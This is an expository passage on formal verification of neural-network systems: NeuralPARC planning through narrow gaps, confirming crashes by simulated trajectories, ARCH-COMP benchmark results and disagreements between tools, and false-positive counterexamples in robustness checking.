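A spurious collision can block an open route for a robot that carries out only plans it can prove safe. Suppose a robot 0.5 m wide has to pass through a 0.8 m gap. If its position can be wrong by up to 0.1 m on either side, it needs 0.7 m and fits. But if the analysis can only prove a bound of 0.2 m, the computed path is 0.9 m wide and the robot stays where it is.

Chung, Jung and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *Guaranteed Reach-Avoid for Black-Box Systems through Narrow Gaps via Neural Network Reachability*, using a simulated car that has to drift sideways into a parking space. Their method, NeuralPARC, trains a small ReLU network to predict the car's path from settings such as its entry speed. It then enlarges the obstacles by the largest prediction error found in tests, shrinks the goal in the same way, and works backwards through each linear piece of the network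 to find safe settings.

An earlier method, PARC, found no safe plan because its error bound was too large. NeuralPARC predicted more accurately and found safe plans in every version tested, taking 1.9 seconds on average with the largest network. A physical model car then followed one such plan ten times, on a similar parking task, without hitting anything.

The guarantee depends on the error bound, which Chung and colleagues estimate from sampled runs. An untested run could have a larger error, so the enlarged obstacles might still be too small. For the model car, they had data for only 60 settings. The smaller error bound opens the gap, but the method loses the soundness of an interval analysis that starts from known equations.

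### Confirming a crash with a simulated trajectory

If an analysis flags a possible crash, a single trajectory can confirm it. This is a forward test repeated over time:

1. Choose one allowed starting state and, if other influences such as the pilot's acceleration can vary, one allowed value for each of them at every step.
2. Run the network and the model of the vehicle in turn, using each new state as the network's next input.
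3. If the trajectory enters the unsafe set, repeat the calculation with narrow sets that include all numerical errors.
4. If one of these sets lies entirely inside the unsafe set, the model really can crash.

Every input after the first comes from the previous step, so the trajectory also proves that the network receives these inputs in the model. Step 3 is necessary because an ordinary simulation only approximates the equations of motion, so if a simulated trajectory barely touches the unsafe set, the contact might be a numerical error. Starting from a single point usually produces much less excess than starting from a whole region, so the sets can stay narrow.

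Two of the four tools in the 2026 ARCH competition, which tests verifiers on systems with neural network controllers, follow this procedure. CORA simulates random runs and then encloses any run that breaks the requirement, while JuliaReach starts from a chosen point and computes with sets throughout (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*). For a model aeroplane, JuliaReach started at the highest allowed value of every variable and confirmed a violation within seven control steps.

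The competition's 12 benchmarks include real violations, proofs of safety and cases that some tools could not settle:

| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | violation | violation | violation |
| Quadrotor | proof | proof, using 1,024 pieces | undecided |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | undecided | proof, using 225 pieces | proof, using 72 pieces |
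| Spacecraft docking | undecided | no result listed | undecided |

For the quadrotor and the double pendulum, a proof by one tool shows that the other tool's failure came from lost precision. The docking benchmark is still unresolved. CORA's simulations look stable, but its computed set "explodes over time". JuliaReach can prove safety if the range of starting speeds is halved. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the requirement, which is non-linear in the spacecraft's position and velocity. The speed limit rises in proportion to distance, and both speed and distance are square roots of sums of squares.

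The controllers in the competition have at most about a thousand neurons, far fewer than the image classifiers that verifiers can handle on their own. They are still hard to verify, partly because they act repeatedly. A controller that balances a pole on a cart acts every 0.02 seconds, so a ten-second proof covers 500 steps. CORA completed this proof only after the range of each starting value was reduced to 40% of its original size. Training a controller on sets of states instead of individual states can also make verification easier. For a navigation controller, it reduced CORA's verification time from 412 seconds to 2.3 seconds.

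A trajectory confirms a crash only for the model and the assumptions behind it. In the competition's VerticalCAS benchmark, the aircraft starts about 130 feet above the intruder and is descending. If its initial descent rate is 22.5 feet per second, the requirement holds when the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration allowed, but fails when the pilot always chooses the worst. The requirement also covers only vertical separation, during ten seconds that begin 25 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation. A violation therefore means that the aircraft are at similar altitudes while still horizontally separated, which is not a near miss.

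Two tools can reach opposite verdicts without either being wrong. Three tools proved that a single pendulum's controller meets its requirement if it updates its command every 0.05 seconds. A fourth, immrax, assumes that the command changes continuously, and the controller violated the requirement in a simulation under this assumption. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, traced such disagreements to differences between the tools' models. An engineer has to check how the real controller updates its command to know which verdict applies.

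### Counterexamples that an expert would not call errors

A change of label can also be a real collision without being a fault. For example, small changes can make a handwritten 0 look like a 6. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025) called such cases false positives and tried to measure how common they are.

They ran α,β-CROWN on networks that classify MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. Experts can't inspect thousands of pictures, so other classifiers replaced them, nine for the digits and 13 for the photographs. A label normally counts as acceptable if about 30% of these classifiers assign it, which means three of the nine or four of the 13. A counterexample is a false positive if the tested network's label for the altered picture is acceptable.

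Afzal and colleagues report false-positive rates of 6.9% for digits and 1.95% for photographs. These rates match only the first network of each kind, where 48 of 695 counterexamples for digits and 12 of 615 for photographs were false positives. Based on the counts for all the networks and settings in their tables, the rates are 5.7% for digits and 3.4% for photographs.

They then inspected the counterexamples for these two networks by eye. The results for the digits show the risk of discarding counterexamples automatically:

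| Verdict of the classifiers | Counterexamples | Of these, a person disagreed on |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable label | 48 | 13 |
| Real fault | 647 | 44 |

Filtering out the 48 cases would have discarded 13 real faults, and for the photographs, 4 real faults out of 12. The classifiers learned from the same kind of pictures as the tested network, so they may share some of its mistakes. Only three of the nine have to agree for a wrong digit to pass. By human judgement, 79 of the 695 digit counterexamples (11.4%) were not faults. The paper reports 12.86%, which doesn't match its counts.

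A filter also checks only the counterexample that the verifier returned, and a clearer fault may exist elsewhere in the same region. Afzal and colleagues therefore changed the requirement so that the verifier looks only for counterexamples with labels that the group doesn't accept for the original picture. On the first digit network, the number of pictures with a counterexample fell only from 695 to 682, and the number with a proof rose from 294 to 307. The new search must therefore have found another counterexample for most of the pictures whose first one was ambiguous. People judged that only 3.22% of the new counterexamples were not faults.

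This search is safer than filtering because it clears a picture only after proving that no unacceptable label can occur. It still depends on which labels the group accepts. If three classifiers wrongly accept a label for the original picture, the verifier will ignore every counterexample with that label, including real faults.
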